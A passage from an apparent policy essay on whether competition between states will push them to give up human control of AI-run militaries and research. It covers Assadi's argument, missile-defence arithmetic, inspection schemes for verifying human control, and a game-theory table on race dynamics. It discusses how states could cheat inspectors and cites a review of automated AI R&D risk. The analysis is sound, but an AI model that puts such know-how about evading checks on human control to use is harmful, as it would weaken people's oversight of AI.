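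METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. That figure measures how much AI contributes to the research. The argument depends on how much faster the research goes when people check less of it, and the estimate doesn't measure that either.

### From a larger economy to conquest

A state that outgrows its rivals may still be unable to conquer them. Assadi suggests that a coalition with 5% of world output might have considerable leverage over the rest of the world if it had nuclear weapons. His example is North Korea, whose economy he estimates at about a twentieth the size of South Korea's. South Korea's central bank estimates it at nearer a sixtieth, which strengthens his point.

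AI could weaken this protection if it helped a state destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons or shoot them down. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI might find submarines and mobile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them.

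A missile defence would have to be almost perfect. If it had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all of 100 warheads would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Against 1,500 warheads, roughly what Russia has deployed on long-range forces, even a 99.9% success rate per warhead would give only a 22% chance of stopping them all. A government considering conquest would also be relying on a system it had never tested in a nuclear war.

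Assadi points out that the result depends on how many states have the defence. If only one state could block nuclear missiles, it might use its own to conquer the world. If every state could block them, nuclear weapons would no longer protect weaker states, and a state with better conventional forces might win.

A growing lead could cause a war before the lead became decisive. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, because a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight early. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

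If nobody can conquer the slower-growing state, it can keep human control at home even as its share of world power shrinks. Estmark might have a hundredth of Norland's output and still require an officer to approve every shot. Unequal growth would then leave most of the world's power outside human control, but it would not force Estmark to give up human control of its own forces.

### Three ways to stop competition from deciding

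Assadi sets out a more general argument in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He is concerned with an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Applied to human control, his reasoning has four premises:

1. Without a world government, nobody can ban a practice that gives states an advantage.
2. Without strong coordination, states cannot give it up together.
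3. Without a strong defensive advantage, a state cannot safely give it up alone.
4. If all three are missing, competition decides.

Assadi concludes that people can be very confident of choosing their future only if they are very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

A world government could enforce a ban because it would have a monopoly on force. Today's international bodies mostly lack that power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with nuclear energy from a state that seeks nuclear weapons, but it cannot send troops. Assadi thinks a world government could arise by agreement, by conquest or from a movement nobody expects. An observer in AD 600 asking who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium, and would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

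He also warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no foreign rivals to show its subjects a better life. Even a well-meaning world government could restore human control only if people were still able to take it back.

His example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers divided the sea into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves, without a government. It helped that any fisher could see if someone else was in his spot.

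Assadi illustrates defensive advantage with the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Foragers there kept their way of life after farmers had taken over most good land elsewhere, because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. A nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack might give a modern state similar protection.

He turns the argument into a minimum probability by multiplying three estimates:

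P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts each of these at 50% gets a minimum of 12.5%. To get a minimum below 5%, they would have to put each below about 37%. Assadi would lower the final figure to allow for the chance that people die out first.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The multiplication gives a minimum only if competition is certain to be decisive whenever the three conditions are missing. If the probability of that were one half, the minimum would be half as large. Assadi himself observes that many practices survive even though they seem to put countries at a disadvantage. For example, many governments restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which kill more people.

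He replies that this freedom may not last. People today have far more wealth than they need to survive, but growth may eventually stop. His argument covers the very long run, including the settlement of space, so he could be right about the distant future even if states kept human control for the rest of this century.

### Whether fast progress leaves time for selection

Assadi argues that rapid technological change leaves selection too little time to converge on the best institutions. This may apply even more strongly to AI, but fast progress could also increase the advantage a successful practice brings each year.

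Suppose states that give up human control start with 10% of world power and grow 30 percentage points a year faster than the others. By the growth formula, their share will have risen to only about 17% if new AI makes their way of organising obsolete after two years, and to 33% if that takes five years. If faster AI progress doubles the yearly advantage but halves the time it lasts, the result is the same. Faster progress therefore makes selection more decisive only if the advantage grows by a larger factor than its duration shrinks.

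Competition is therefore unlikely to spread one particular way of running an AI-controlled army across the world. There is less reason to expect humans to keep control in general, because each new generation of AI might again give an advantage to states that remove people. Armies moved from muskets to rifles to machine guns without going back to the pike. On the other hand, new AI might make human review faster and cheaper, and the advantage could then move to states that had kept it. Governments might also imitate a rival long before unequal growth had its full effect.

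### What inspectors would have to check

Coordination is the most practical of Assadi's three conditions, but states would need a way to check that rivals were complying. Chin and colleagues list four things people need to be in control, and each suggests something to inspect.

| What control requires | What inspectors could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| People can set and change the goals | The system obeys when officers give it a new objective | Show inspectors a different version of the software |
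| Sensing, deciding and acting work together | Accurate reports arrive in time and a stop order works | Disable the stop order after the visit |
| Enough capacity to deal with problems | There are enough trained staff for the number of decisions | Move the staff elsewhere afterwards |
| The parts serve the same goals | Suppliers' software follows the commander's orders | Leave a system off the list |

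Ali Dasdan argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that such verification is impossible. Nuclear inspectors can look for large enrichment plants and measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but a state can copy AI software instantly and train it in secret. Civilian and military AI also use the same models and hardware, so inspectors cannot use these to identify military systems. To check whether a drone waits for approval, they would need to read its code, but no army wants a rival to see targeting code that might reveal its weaknesses.

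Supporters of verification can reply that the largest AI systems need physical equipment. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors who knew where the chips were could later use these records to check whether a state had broken agreed limits on training. This answers part of Dasdan's objection, but checking how states train AI would not show whether an officer controls a weapon.

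In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. The army would publish only a short code calculated from the record. If inspectors later asked about a suspicious attack, the army would have to produce the record, and the inspectors could check it against the code to detect any changes. This would let the army keep its methods secret while preventing it from altering the record unnoticed after publishing the code. But the record could not prove that the operator understood the situation, and an army could fake it before publishing the code.

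States might also be able to prove facts about their software without revealing it. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true while keeping the information behind it secret. A state could perhaps use one to prove that a program contains an approval step, but inspectors would still need to know that the drone runs that program.

Even reading the code might not be enough. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked sound but could be made to give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a state could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

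Dasdan is probably right that nobody could guarantee compliance, especially in wartime, when an army might need only minutes to change a setting. But imperfect inspections can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that states deposit money they would lose if they broke an environmental treaty, so the penalty would not depend on their agreeing to pay it later. Deposits would be less useful in a war for survival, where the gain from cheating could be worth more than any sum of money.

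Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but its declarations do not bind its members.

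METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what independent checks could achieve. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and other confidential data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and an army would be much less willing to give it to a rival's inspectors, so the compact may prove easier to apply to companies than to weapons.

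### How belief in a race can cause delegation

Governments may give up human control because they expect their rivals to, even if no rival has gained anything by doing so. The table gives an invented example of what each outcome is worth to a state.

| | Rival keeps control | Rival gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps control | 10 | 0 |
| State gives it up | 8 | 4 |

In this example, a state does best if both sides keep control, but is badly hurt if it keeps control and its rival does not. Keeping control is the better choice if the state thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Two governments that put this chance at 80% will both keep control. If alarming speeches lower their estimates to 60%, both will give up control, as each feared the other would.

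If giving up control while the rival kept it were worth 12 instead of 8, a state would gain by giving up control no matter what it expected its rival to do. Dasdan assumes that AI development has this structure, with each side better off accelerating whatever the others do. But he also argues that the risk of catastrophe makes winning the race worth less than nothing. If that is true, a state that trusted its rivals to hold back would do better to hold back too. His two claims are compatible only if governments ignore or underestimate the risk.

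Rendall and colleagues think the United States may be helping to create a race. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American haste could push China into a race it would not otherwise have entered.

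Researchers could look for several signs that the pressure on a government is real. The government's own trials would show that forces which wait for approval lose more often, or that reviewed projects grow much more slowly. The government would remove people from decisions mainly where seconds matter, and would do so after a rival had succeeded with the same change rather than in response to a forecast or a sales pitch. If intelligence showed that the rival had kept its officers in charge, the government would slow the handover to AI or restore its own approval rule.

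Governments do not always slow a military buildup when they learn that a rival is weaker than they feared. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after satellite photographs had disproved the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. If a government kept removing people from its decisions after learning that its rival had not done so, pressure from that rival could not be the main reason.
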